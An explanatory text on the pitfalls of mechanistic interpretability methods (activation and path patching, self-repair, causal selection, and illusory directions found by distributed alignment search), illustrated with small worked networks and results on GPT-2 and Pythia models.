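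Passing both tests wouldn't make a component the only cause either. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the two words together. Denoising the neuron fully restores "Prize", and noising it removes "Prize". The head is also a cause, because without it the neuron would not receive "Nobel", but the neuron's clean value already reflects the head's output. For the same reason, patching the model's entire final state always restores the answer but doesn't show where the model computed it.

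The same caution applies to whole circuits, because a circuit that is sufficient for a task may be one of many. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five models, using common words for some circuits and rare words for others. Circuits from the same model differed in structure but worked on each other's inputs. Repeated searches with the same kind of words also gave different circuits.

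### Patching a single path

Patching a component changes everything that later components receive from it. Path patching changes only what travels along a chosen route. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, explain it with a two-layer network in which each layer adds its result to a running total:

*a* = *x* + *f*₀(*x*), *y* = *a* + *f*₁(*a*)

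The first layer, *f*₀, affects the output, *y*, both directly, because *a* is part of *y*, and through *f*₁. If both layers double their input and *x* is 1, then *f*₀ outputs 2, *a* is 3 and *y* is 3 + 6 = 9. We can then replace the output of *f*₀ with 0, its value when *x* is 0.

| Where the replacement goes | *a* in the final sum | *f*₁'s output | *y* | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere (ordinary run) | 3 | 6 | 9 | – |
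| Both routes | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Direct route only | 1 | 6 | 7 | 2 |
| Route through *f*₁ only | 3 | 2 | 5 | 4 |

The code patches one route by computing *a* twice, once with the old output of *f*₀ and once with the new one, and sending each version to a different place. Ordinary patching would give the total effect of 6 without showing that two thirds of it passes through the second layer.

Wang and colleagues used path patching to work backwards from the answer in the name task. They first patched each head's direct path to the logits. Three late heads, which they called Name Movers, strongly raised the correct name's lead, and two others lowered it. They then patched the paths into the Name Movers and found four S-Inhibition heads, which make the Name Movers pay less attention to the repeated name. They kept tracing backwards this way and found a circuit of 26 heads.

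Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also use path patching to test a finished explanation. They replace the signals on every path that should not matter if the explanation is correct, then measure how much the model's performance on each example changes. They tested a simple account of how a pair of attention heads in a two-layer model repeats text from earlier in a prompt. The account scored 28.2 per cent, where 0 per cent is no better than assuming that these heads do nothing. Adding paths through other first-layer heads raised the score to 48.6 per cent. The simple account correctly identified which heads mattered but omitted much of the information they used.

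### States the network never enters

Patching can combine values from real runs into a state that the network never produces. Suppose that a layer has two units and that its ordinary states fill a circle of radius 1 around zero, including the points (1, 0) and (0, 1). Copying the first unit's value from (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and therefore outside the circle. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove that some patch between ordinary states will produce a state outside the normal range unless every combination of the units' ordinary values can occur.

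Such a state can make a component look responsible for a decision that it never influences in ordinary use. In an example from Grant and colleagues, a network decides by the sign of

*y* = *h*₁ − *h*₂ + ½*h*₃ + ½*h*₄

On every ordinary run *h*₁ and *h*₂ are equal, so they cancel, and *h*₃ and *h*₄ settle the decision.

| Run | *h*₁ | *h*₂ | *h*₃ | *h*₄ | *y* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First input | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
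| Second input | 3 | 3 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| First input, *h*₂ from the second | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

The patch flips the decision and gives exactly the second input's score, a recovery of 1. The score changed only because the patch broke the balance between *h*₁ and *h*₂, but a researcher would naturally conclude that *h*₂ carries the decision. Grant and colleagues think such exact cancellation is unlikely in practical models, though it could arise if a layer's inputs vary in only a few ways.

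The second example doesn't depend on cancellation. A small network classifies inputs as A or B. An experimenter adds the average difference between the two classes' activations to the activations for B inputs, and the decision changes to A, as she predicted. But for one B input, the score after this change comes entirely from a hidden unit that is inactive on every ordinary input of either class. If she moves the altered state to the nearest point between ordinary A states, the unit becomes inactive and the decision no longer changes. For that input, the original intervention produced the predicted result through a mechanism that the network doesn't normally use.

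Grant and colleagues measured how far three common methods move a real model's activations: adding an average difference, rebuilding activations with an SAE, and patching a learned subspace. All three produced sets of activations that were further from ordinary activations than ordinary activations were from each other. They point out that this doesn't necessarily make the methods' conclusions wrong, because the unusual part of an activation can't affect the output if the later layers don't use it.

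Whether an unusual state is a problem also depends on the claim being tested. Setting *h*₂ to 3 in the four-unit network correctly shows that *h*₂ has a weight on the output, but it is a bad test of whether *h*₂ explains the network's ordinary decisions. Some claims, such as the one about the preempting cause in the backup network, can only be tested using unusual states.

An intervention that seems harmless on one set of prompts may not be harmless on another. Grant and colleagues extend their second example so that the altered state still gives class A in some contexts but makes the network output a third class in others, where an ordinary state would not. They recommend reporting how far an intervention moves the activations and repeating it in different contexts. Checking whether normally silent units switch on would also have exposed the hidden route. For learned interventions, they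 added a training penalty that kept the altered states closer to ordinary ones without making the interventions less accurate. They warn that smaller departures reduce the risk of hidden routes but don't eliminate it.

### Two components at once

Suppose patching a head raises the logit difference by 0.5. A researcher describing the whole circuit will probably reuse that figure to describe what happens after an earlier head has changed. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, show that patching one component at a time generally can't test whether the figure still applies.

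Suppose component A feeds component B, which normally copies A's output. Let *a* and *b* be their outputs, both 0 on the clean run. If a researcher patches A and lets B recompute, the state lies on the line *b* = *a*. If she patches B, A keeps its clean value, so the state lies on the line *a* = 0. She can't reach any state outside these two lines by patching only one component.

The term *a*(*b* − *a*) is zero on both lines. On the first, *b* − *a* is 0, and on the second, *a* is 0. At *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, however, it is −1. She therefore can't tell these two mechanisms apart:

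first: *y* = *a* + *b*

second: *y* = *a* + *b* + *a*(*b* − *a*)

| Experiment | *a* | *b* | First *y* | Second *y* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean run | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A set to 1, B recomputes | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| B set to 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A set to 1, B held at 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Setting A alone or B alone to any value gives the same result in both mechanisms, so more data of the same kind wouldn't distinguish them. But they imply different causal claims. With B held at 0, setting A to 1 raises *y* by 1 in the first mechanism and has no effect in the second. Raising *b* from 0 to 1 adds 1 to *y* in both mechanisms when *a* is 0, but when *a* is 1 it adds 2 in the second.

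Kadu and colleagues calculate how much can stay hidden in this way. A cubic formula in *a* and *b* has ten coefficients. Along one line it reduces to a cubic in a single variable, which has four. The two lines share the clean state, so together they fix 4 + 4 − 1 = 7 quantities and leave three of the ten dimensions (30.0 per cent) hidden. With five components there are 56 coefficients, and five lines through the clean state fix only 16, which leaves 40 dimensions (71.4 per cent) hidden.

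These figures assume that each component's output depends linearly on the earlier one's. If the connection passes through a normalisation step, only terms of the fifth degree or higher can be completely invisible to single-component patching, and if it passes through a softmax (the function that computes attention weights), no polynomial term can. Consistent with this, no cubic term was completely invisible in 185 runs on GPT-2 small and two larger models. But the evidence from single-component patching was often weak. In 171 runs, the interaction predicted from the connection was more than ten times larger, in mean square, when both components were patched together than when only one was. Kadu and colleagues designed this analysis after collecting the data. It shows how visible such an interaction would be, but does not show that the models contain one.

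To test for an interaction directly, they add the two missing experiments, one with both components patched and one with A patched while B stays at its clean value. They then compute

*T* = *y*(both patched) − *y*(A patched, B held) − *y*(B patched) + *y*(clean)

*T* is how much B's effect changes when A changes. With the numbers in the table, *T* is 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0 for the first mechanism and 2 − 0 − 1 + 0 = 1 for the second.

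They applied this test to the name circuit in GPT-2 small, with an S-Inhibition head as A and a Name Mover as B. In the median run, changing the S-Inhibition head altered the Name Mover's effect by a root mean square of 2.62 per cent of its typical size across the tested states. The largest change in a single state had a median of 17.4 per cent across runs. A formula fitted to the single-component data predicted *T* much less accurately than guessing zero, with a typical error of 7.45 logits compared with 0.010.

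A replication on 24 new prompts, with criteria that Kadu and colleagues had registered in advance, met both of its standards for a small change in all eight sentence templates. It also included a comparison with heads that have no known role in the task, but most of their interactions were too small to distinguish reliably from numerical error. Because the registered plan required every criterion to pass, Kadu and colleagues still call the result exploratory. The experiment also tests only how the two heads' outputs combine, because they forced the Name Mover's output to chosen values. This deliberately overrides the main way the S-Inhibition heads work in Wang and colleagues' account, which is by changing what the Name Movers attend to and therefore what they output.

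## Naming one component when several share the work

GPT-2 small needs about two dozen attention heads to answer "Mary" in the name task. A researcher who writes that one Name Mover head causes the answer may be right about that head, but readers may conclude that the others matter less. Researchers sometimes have a good reason to single out one head, but sometimes they do it because their experiment couldn't detect the others.

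### Why explanations name one cause

A forest fire needs wood, oxygen and a spark, but people usually explain it by citing a dropped cigarette. Philosophers call this causal selection. An explanation names one or two of the conditions an event depended on and treats the rest as background. The nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill called the choice "capricious". He thought speakers mostly leave out what their listeners already take for granted, and have no scientific reason for doing so. According to *Explaining Causal Selection with Explanatory Causal Economy* (Franklin-Hall, 2015), most philosophers have agreed with Mill that the choice is pragmatic.

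Specifying a comparison can make the choice of component less arbitrary. The philosopher Kenneth Waters explains a fruit fly's red eyes by whatever caused eye color to vary within a given population. The cause is a gene if the flies differ only in that gene, but it is temperature if they are genetically identical and were raised at different temperatures, even though the red-eyed fly itself is the same in both cases. In activation patching, the two prompts set the comparison.

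Franklin-Hall objects that this doesn't explain why people choose one comparison over another, even though their choices follow regular patterns. She proposes that a good explanation balances abstraction against stability. It should rule out few ways the world might have been, and it should make the event much more stable. To measure stability, she considers many situations slightly different from the actual one and counts those in which the event still happens. The stability boost is how much this count rises when the named factor is guaranteed to be present. The best explanation has the highest ratio of stability boost to possibilities ruled out.

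Suppose a model refuses only when components A and B are both on. A is on for 99 per cent of prompts and B for 10 per cent, independently, so the model refuses 9.9 per cent of the time. Keeping A on all the time would raise this by 0.1 percentage points, to 10 per cent. Keeping B on all the time would raise it by 89.1 points, to 99 per cent. If A and B are about equally simple to describe, B is the better explanation of the refusals, just as a cigarette is usually a better explanation of a fire than oxygen is. But in a factory designed to keep oxygen out, oxygen would be a good explanation of a fire. Likewise, A would be the better explanation on prompts where B was nearly always on and A rarely was.

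Franklin-Hall wants the choice to depend on how the event came about, not on who is asking, but she takes no position on whether her set of nearby situations is objective. In an interpretability experiment, the researcher chooses the prompts, and that choice partly determines which component is picked out. The boost also doesn't measure how much a component contributes. On any run where the model refuses, A and B are equally necessary, since ablating either one stops the refusal. B can explain why the model refused this prompt and not most others, but that doesn't show that refusal is located in B.

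### Redundant causes and broken chains

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) argues that experiments that test one component at a time can also miss causes altogether. In one of its examples, two neurons feed a third unit whose response levels off. Suppose each neuron adds 4 to the unit's input, and the unit applies the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. With both neurons active, the unit's output is 0.9997. Removing either neuron lowers the output by less than 0.02, but removing both lowers it to 0.5. A researcher who tested the neurons separately would probably discard both.

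In a more realistic case, one neuron detects geographical terms, another detects political terms, and both help a model name a country. Their effects may be indistinguishable on a narrow set of questions. Mueller recommends using more varied prompts, and activating components where they are normally off as well as ablating them where they are on.

He also considers backups, and says simple ablation would find the main component but miss its backup until the main one was gone. This is true only if the backup does just part of the main component's work. In the backup network described earlier, the backup replaces the main unit completely, so the search finds neither unit.

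Another problem is that causal effects do not always carry through a chain. A hiker sees a boulder rolling towards him, ducks and survives. His survival depended on ducking, and his ducking depended on the boulder, but he would also have survived without the boulder. Similarly, component A in a network may strongly affect B, and B may strongly affect the output, while A has little effect on the output. According to Halpern, this cannot happen if A can produce every value that B can take and every path from A to the output passes through B. Mueller expects few neurons or heads to meet these conditions, because other units also influence B and other paths bypass it.

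A researcher who keeps only components that affect the output will therefore tend to miss those that build the intermediate results. An earlier study of Pythia 70M, an open language model, found a circuit for continuing numbered lists. The circuit included an SAE feature for "the next item in a sequence", but nothing that fed into it. Mueller repeated the search using that feature's activation as the metric. He found earlier features for particular numbers, then for lists of numbers, then for increasing sequences. The search also returned features that are active inside citations, perhaps only because the texts contained many citations. Keeping such local causes makes a circuit more complete but also more cluttered.

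One objection is that effects in neural networks come in degrees, so a shared cause should show up as a small effect rather than none. Mueller answers that effect sizes aren't preserved along a chain either, and that researchers usually discard effects below some cutoff, which reduces graded effects to a list of causes and non-causes. Publishing all the effect sizes would solve the cutoff problem, but it wouldn't help with the two neurons above, because their large joint effect can't be inferred from their small separate ones. It is unclear how common such cases are. Mueller concedes that nobody had yet demonstrated true overdetermination in a large language model, and that the effects of several causes often add up, in which case each one is detectable.

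### When later components make up for a loss

Backups, by contrast, do occur in trained models. Wang and colleagues found heads in GPT-2 small that start moving the name to the output when the Name Movers are ablated. They suggested that these backups came from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar behaviour in Chinchilla 7B, a language model trained without dropout. They ablated one layer at a time on 1,209 factual prompts and compared the layer's direct contribution to the answer's logit with the fall in that logit after ablation. For most prompts and layers, the fall was smaller than the direct contribution, whereas it should have been larger if later layers had depended on the missing output. In the middle layers, changes in later components restored about 70 per cent of the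 loss. Some of this came from a later attention layer that contributed more than usual, and the rest came from late MLPs that pushed the top answer's logit down less than they normally do.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) extended the finding to single heads, ordinary text and several model families. In its example, a head directly contributes 0.5 to a logit, but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, so self-repair is 0.3. The amount of self-repair varied greatly from token to token and sometimes exceeded the head's direct contribution, so that removing a helpful head improved the prediction. Perhaps 30 per cent of the repair came from the last normalisation step, which divides the residual stream by its overall size. Ablating a head tends to shrink the stream, so this step scales up everything that remains, even if no other component changes.

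In *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (late 2026), Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu asked whether the remaining repair involves a takeover at all. They studied four models that judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict. They moved these neurons in steps from their normal values towards the values for the opposite verdict, and measured how much 81 later units contributed at each step. The contributions of 68 units changed roughly in a straight line, and 52 of those changed in the direction that offset the loss.

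Ahmad and colleagues call these 52 units counterweights. Suppose a neuron adds 2 to the score and a counterweight always subtracts a quarter of what the neuron adds. The score is then 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. Ablating the neuron removes both the 2 it adds and the 0.5 the counterweight subtracts, so the score falls by only 1.5. The 0.5 difference looks like repair, although no unit has taken over the neuron's work.

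A takeover can also produce a straight line, as with the backup unit in the earlier network, which follows *h*₂ = 1 − *h*₁. The two cases differ on an ordinary run, where the backup contributes nothing and the counterweight subtracts. The study included both idle and opposing units. Ahmad and colleagues tested only one kind of judgement, and chose units whose outputs favour or suppress words related to truth and falsity.

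Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured how repair changes with model size on the name task, using six Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. After ablating heads that retrieve the correct name, they either let the rest of the model respond or froze the main responding heads (backups and heads that suppress the answer) at their ordinary outputs. The figures for the smallest and largest models are in logits.

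| Model | Direct contribution removed | Loss when other heads respond | Loss when the main responders are frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.73 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 1.02 |

An ordinary ablation would make the retrieval heads in the small model look useless or slightly harmful, whereas removing a similar contribution from the large model does lasting damage. One reason is that suppression offsets about 25 per cent of the final logit difference in the small model but only 5 per cent in the large one, so ablation releases less suppression in the large model. The large model still has useful backups, since freezing only those raised its loss from 0.58 to 0.88. These results come from sentences built on fixed templates, so they don't show that large models repair themselves less on other tasks.

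Networks can also compensate when components are damaged rather than removed. When Gupta and colleagues coarsely rounded the weights of ten retrieval heads in the 410M model, the heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70 logits, but the output fell by only 0.54. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) compares ablations in an image model with equally large changes unrelated to what the ablated part computed, and reports that compensation depends on the content removed, not just the size of the change.

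### Toxicity and the topic of conversation

Self-repair makes components look less important than they are. A component can also look more important than it is if it responds to something that often accompanies the behaviour. For example, if political prompts draw more toxic replies, a component that is active on political prompts may seem responsible for toxicity. *Removing Spurious Correlation from Neural Network Interpretations* (Fotouhi, Bahadori and colleagues, 2024) investigates whether such correlations make toxicity look concentrated in fewer components than it is.

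Two small language models, Bloomz and Phi-3-mini, completed prompts from a toxicity dataset. GPT-4 labelled 7.5 per cent of Bloomz's replies and 5.2 per cent of Phi-3-mini's as toxic. The researchers sorted the prompts into three clusters by meaning to represent topic. For each MLP layer, they estimated an indirect effect, which is how much toxicity would change if the prompt stayed the same but the MLP had the activations that another prompt produces. They estimated these effects without patching, by weighting the recorded runs so that prompt and topic were no longer correlated. With this adjustment, the estimated effects were spread more evenly across the MLPs, especially in Bloomz, so toxicity looked less localised.

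The evidence is thin, and Fotouhi and colleagues call the experiments preliminary. The clusters differed little in toxicity, ranging from 6.6 to 8.7 per cent for Bloomz, and nobody disabled the MLPs to check whether toxicity fell. The method also assumes that any prompt could occur with any activations, whereas in a network the prompt determines the activations. Compressing the data reduced this problem but didn't remove it.

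The topic reaches the model only through the prompt, so it can't influence the reply by a separate route. An MLP that detects politics and thereby makes replies more toxic is a real cause of toxicity, and controlling for topic could hide its effect. The adjusted estimates are more useful for the narrower question of which MLPs matter for toxicity among prompts on the same topic.

Researchers still look for small sets of responsible components. *CausalDetox* (2026) selects a minimal set of attention heads as necessary and sufficient for toxic text, again using an estimate from observational data. A minimal set may be a sensible choice for changing a model's behaviour, but it is a poor list of causes because it tends to leave out heads that do the same work as those in it.

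### Many circuits for one task

Repeated searches for the circuit behind the same task can find quite different circuits. Makou and colleagues extracted circuits for copying, each a set of connections between components, from five Pythia models. In the largest model, two circuits found with words of the same frequency shared 38.5 per cent of their combined connections on average, compared with 36.6 per cent for words of different frequencies. Most of the difference between circuits therefore came from repeating the search, and only a little from the words.

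Makou and colleagues then tested whether connections found only with words of one frequency, such as rare words, helped specifically with those words. When they added these connections to the core shared by all the circuits, accuracy on words of other frequencies rose 81 to 97 per cent as much as accuracy on the words used to find the connections. The same tests did detect a difference in small networks trained to use different components for two rules, so the tests can detect real specialisation. They don't cover specialisation inside a component or at particular token positions.

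Removing any one of the 75 circuits reduced accuracy to 0.44 per cent or less. Copying therefore depended on each circuit, but it does not follow that every connection in a circuit was necessary or had a distinct role.

A circuit's score also depends on whether researchers test individual connections or whole components. Suppose that a head sends its output to twenty later components, and the circuit includes only one of those connections. A strict test keeps that connection and disrupts the other nineteen, while a lenient test keeps all twenty because the head belongs to the circuit. Makou and colleagues found that the lenient test raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points, so much of the accuracy attributed to the circuit came from connections outside it.

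### Stating a component's share

Suppose ten components each add 1 to a refusal score, for a total of 10. The model refuses when the score is above a threshold.

| Threshold | Score after removing one component | Result | Removals needed to stop the refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.5 | 9 | Complies | 1 |
| 8.5 | 9 | Refuses | 2 |
| 4.5 | 9 | Refuses | 6 |

Suppose ten components each add 1 to a score, and the model refuses if the score exceeds 9.5. A researcher who ablates only component 4 will find that the refusal disappears, and may report that component 4 accounts for all of it. Ablating any of the other nine alone would support the same claim about that component. If the threshold were 8.5, ablating any one component would leave the refusal in place, and the same reasoning would give each a share of zero. Measuring the score instead of the decision would show that each component contributes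 a tenth of the score in both cases.

Causal selection can make component 4 stand out even more. Suppose the threshold is 9.5 and the other nine components each add 1 on every prompt, while component 4 adds 1 on harmful prompts and 0 on harmless ones. Component 4 then explains the whole difference in refusal between the two kinds of prompt, but it supplies only a tenth of the score on a harmful prompt.

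A component's share of the work is harder to define when the components' effects don't add up. In *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024) ablate many random subsets of components and fit a score to each component, so that adding the scores predicts the output. They tested this on an image classifier with 22,720 components by removing new random sets of 5 per cent of the components. The predictions had an average correlation of 0.65 with the actual outputs, compared with 0.34 for predictions based on removing one component at a time.

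The max network, in which either of two units is enough for a refusal, shows why it helps to test subsets. Removing one unit at a time gives both a score of zero. If all four combinations of keeping and removing the units are equally common, the average output is 1 when *h*₁ is present and 0.5 when it is absent, so *h*₁ scores 0.5, and so does *h*₂. But the backup network gives the same outputs for those four combinations, so its idle backup would also score 0.5, despite contributing nothing on the ordinary run.

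To describe a component's share fairly, researchers must therefore report both its direct contribution on ordinary runs and the effect of removing it, and state whether later components could change in response. They should also give the total and the other components' results on the same measure, since a share means little without them. If removing several components together has a much larger or smaller effect than the separate removals suggest, a single percentage is misleading, and they should report the joint effect beside it. They must also specify the prompts, the replacement value and any threshold. For the first row of the table, a researcher could write: "On this prompt, component 4 and nine others each supplied 1 of the 10 points in the refusal score. Setting any one of them to zero stopped the refusal, because the score was only half a point above the threshold."

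## Learned directions that have more effect than the network gives them

Researchers can measure each attention head's share of a behaviour, but they can't test every direction, because even a small layer has infinitely many. Instead, they can use an optimiser to search for a direction that changes the output in the desired way when patched. The direction it finds will usually score well, since the optimiser selected it for its score. But patching it can have a larger effect on the output than anything the network itself does at that layer.

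### How the search works

Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Atticus Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, extends activation patching from whole components to directions. The model processes a base prompt, and a source prompt supplies the replacement value. Let *b* and *s* be the layer's states on the two prompts, and let *d* be a direction of length 1. The patch replaces only the part of the state that lies along *d*:

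new state = *b* + (*s*·*d* − *b*·*d*)*d*

The dot product *s*·*d* multiplies matching coordinates and adds the results, which gives the position of *s* along *d*. Grant and colleagues point out that patching a single neuron is the special case in which *d* points along that neuron's axis.

The search has four steps:

1. Start with a random direction.
2. Patch along it for many pairs and compute the loss, a number that falls as the patched model becomes more likely to give the source prompt's answer. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) uses the standard choice, cross-entropy, which is −log *p* if *p* is the probability of that answer.
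3. Adjust the direction slightly to lower the loss, without changing the model's weights, and repeat.
4. Test the final direction on new pairs.

DAS can also learn a subspace of many directions, and how many to use, but it doesn't always succeed. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) used it to look for the carried digit in addition, with 1,024 training pairs. The learned subspaces took up about half of the 4,096 available dimensions, but patching them produced the intended digit in only 1.6 per cent of cases in one version of the model and 12.5 per cent in another.

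### A direction made of two unrelated parts

Patching along a direction can change the output only if the two prompts' states differ along that direction and moving along it can affect the output. A direction that the network uses has both properties. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that a direction can also have both because it combines one part that differs between the prompts with another, unrelated part that can affect the output.

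Their example is a network with three hidden units that outputs whatever number *x* it receives:

*h*₁ = *x*, *h*₂ = 0, *h*₃ = *x*

*y* = 0·*h*₁ + 2·*h*₂ + 1·*h*₃

Unit *h*₁ varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. Unit *h*₂ has a weight of 2 on the output but is dormant, because it is 0 on every input. The input affects the output only through unit *h*₃.

Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, and we patch along the sum of *h*₁ and *h*₂, which is the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2. The base state has a component of 1/√2 along this direction, and the source state has 5/√2. The patch moves the base state by the difference, 4/√2, which adds 2 to both *h*₁ and *h*₂.

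| Copied from the run with *x* = 5 | *h*₁ | *h*₂ | *h*₃ | *y* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| *h*₁ | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| *h*₂ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Both *h*₁ and *h*₂ | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| *h*₃ | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Whole state | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Patching the direction has the same effect on the output as patching *h*₃, although copying *h*₁ and *h*₂ in full has no effect. The difference in the disconnected unit pushes the dormant unit to 2, a value it never has on an ordinary run. DAS compares directions only by the outputs they produce, so it does not favor *h*₃ over this direction.

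### The tests on GPT-2

MLP layers are a good place to look for such directions in a real model, because the weights show which directions are disconnected. In GPT-2 small, each MLP has 3,072 neurons, and a matrix converts their values into the 768 numbers that the layer adds to the residual stream. At least 2,304 dimensions of the neurons' state therefore have no effect on anything later. These dimensions form the matrix's null space, and the directions perpendicular to them form its row space.

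Makelov and colleagues split a learned direction into a null-space part and a row-space part, then run three tests. First, they patch along the row-space part alone, which should work about as well as patching along the full direction if the network uses that direction. Second, they check whether ordinary activations vary mainly along the null-space part, as would happen if the row-space part were dormant. Third, they patch the whole layer.

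Makelov and colleagues applied these tests to the name task in GPT-2 small, where the S-Inhibition heads pass information to the Name Mover heads about whether the repeated name came first or second. Wang and colleagues had found no significant role for the MLP in layer 8, which lies between the two groups of heads. Makelov and colleagues trained one DAS direction in that MLP and another in the residual stream just after it. They patched between sentences with the names in opposite orders, so a successful patch makes the model give the wrong name. The table shows how much each patch reduced the logit difference between the correct and wrong names, as a percentage of its original value. Above 100 per cent, the wrong name has the higher logit on average.

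| Patched | Fall in the correct name's lead | Answers switched to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Its row-space part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its row-space part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Patching the MLP direction removed nearly half of the correct name's lead, but most of this effect disappeared without the direction's disconnected part, and patching the whole MLP slightly helped the correct name. The residual-stream direction kept most of its effect when reduced to the part that three Name Movers use to decide where to attend. This part is called its "row space" here because no direction in the residual stream is disconnected from everything later. Other evidence also supports this direction, since the S-Inhibition heads were the only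 heads whose output along it depended on the order of the names.

Makelov and colleagues also trained a direction in an MLP with random weights and added the change it produced to the real MLP's output. This lowered the correct name's lead more than the direction in the original MLP had, so the effect seems to depend on where the layer is rather than what it learned. They expect such directions to exist in any MLP between two components that communicate through the residual stream, because the MLP receives the signal passing between them and its output matrix can write in almost any direction.

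They also trained directions to change facts in GPT-2 XL, for instance to make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Patching along these directions often worked, but patching only the row-space part of a direction, or the whole MLP, had little effect. They also showed that a patch of this kind is equivalent to a small edit to the MLP's weights, which may explain why other researchers could edit facts in layers that didn't appear to store them.

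### Are these effects illusions?

Makelov and colleagues call the MLP direction an "interpretability illusion". Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the term in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. Geiger also co-wrote the conference version of *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, in which Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) add that the effect seems strongest when DAS overfits a small dataset.

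Wu and colleagues object that good directions can fail the row-space test. In the three-unit network, the row-space part of *h*₃ is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and they calculate that patching along it raises the output from 1 to only 1.8, which is 20 per cent of the full effect. But they use a vector of length 0.45, and patching along a direction requires a vector of length 1. After rescaling, the state becomes (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 5, so *h*₃ passes. The bad direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 also passes, because a network with one output has only one row-space direction and both tests patch along the same line. Wu and colleagues are therefore right that the test can't separate good directions from bad ones in this network, though not for the reason they give. The problem doesn't carry over to GPT-2's MLP, whose row space has 768 dimensions.

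Wu and colleagues also consider the MLP effect too small to matter. The patch switched only 4.2 per cent of answers, and they interpret this as a failure to find anything. Their own search switched about 4 per cent of answers in the MLP and 70 per cent in the residual stream. They add that the fall in the logit difference can exaggerate an effect. If the correct name's probability drops from 0.505 to 0.5025, its lead over the other name halves but the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had already argued in 2023 that a patch can matter even if it switches few answers. Four heads write the position signal and three heads mainly read it, so one component alone could make a real contribution without switching the answer.

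Wu and colleagues' criticism of the factual experiment is stronger. Each direction was trained and tested on a single pair of facts, so DAS only had to find some way of producing the source prompt's answer. Success at this doesn't show where the model stores either fact. The name task is less open to this criticism, because its test sentences used new names, objects, places and templates.

The deeper disagreement is about description. We can replace *h*₁ and *h*₂ in the three-unit network with the directions (1, 1, 0)/√2 and (−1, 1, 0)/√2. The output is then

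*y* = *x* − *x* + *x*

Each term is one direction's contribution. In this description, the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 carries a real copy of the input, which the next direction normally cancels. Wu and colleagues would treat well-supported cases like this as "evidence of latent causal structure".

Makelov and colleagues accept that an MLP could contain two signals that cancel, but they find this unlikely as a general explanation, because nearly every MLP between two communicating components would have to contain such a pair. The experiment with random weights supports them, since training can't have put such a pair into untrained weights. In GPT-2, patching the MLP direction moves the model towards the wrong name, and Wu and colleagues are right that this is a fact about the network. Patching the whole MLP doesn't move the answer that way, though, so the MLP doesn't supply the order of the names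 to the model on ordinary runs.

### When a part has more effect than the whole

*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) turns this comparison with the whole state into a general measure. It starts from a puzzling pattern in published results, where patching one learned direction often changes the output more than whole-state patching, which copies the entire state at the same place, including its part along that direction. Whole-state patching is a useful reference because it involves no training, so its effect can't come from a training objective.

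The explanation is simplest when the change is small enough that the output responds linearly. Let *w* be the gradient of the output with respect to the state. A change Δ in the state then changes the output by *w*·Δ. If we split Δ into two perpendicular parts, their effects add up to the effect of Δ, so one part can have a larger effect than Δ only if the other moves the output in the opposite direction.

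In Tanyel and Ayvaz's example, the source prompt changes the first coordinate of the state by 1 and leaves the second unchanged. The output is the sum of the two coordinates, so patching the whole state changes the output by 1. The direction with the largest effect lies halfway between the change in the state and the gradient.

| Change in the state (rounded) | First coordinate | Second coordinate | Effect on the output |
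|---|---|---|---|
| Along the learned direction | 0.854 | 0.354 | 1.207 |
| The rest | 0.146 | −0.354 | −0.207 |
| Whole state | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Patching along the learned direction has more effect than patching the whole state because it changes the second coordinate, which is the same on both prompts. In the full patch, the rest of the change cancels this. The full patch has no competing signal that reduces its effect on the output, so the direction's larger effect is not evidence that it isolates the variable more cleanly.

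The same arithmetic applies to the three-unit network. Patching from input 5 into input 1 along the directions (1, 1, 0)/√2, (−1, 1, 0)/√2 and *h*₃ changes the output by 4, −4 and 4 respectively, which add up to the change of 4 from patching the whole state. Tanyel and Ayvaz's formula gives another direction with a larger effect than any of these. Patching along it would raise the output from 1 to about 9.3, although the source input gives only 5.

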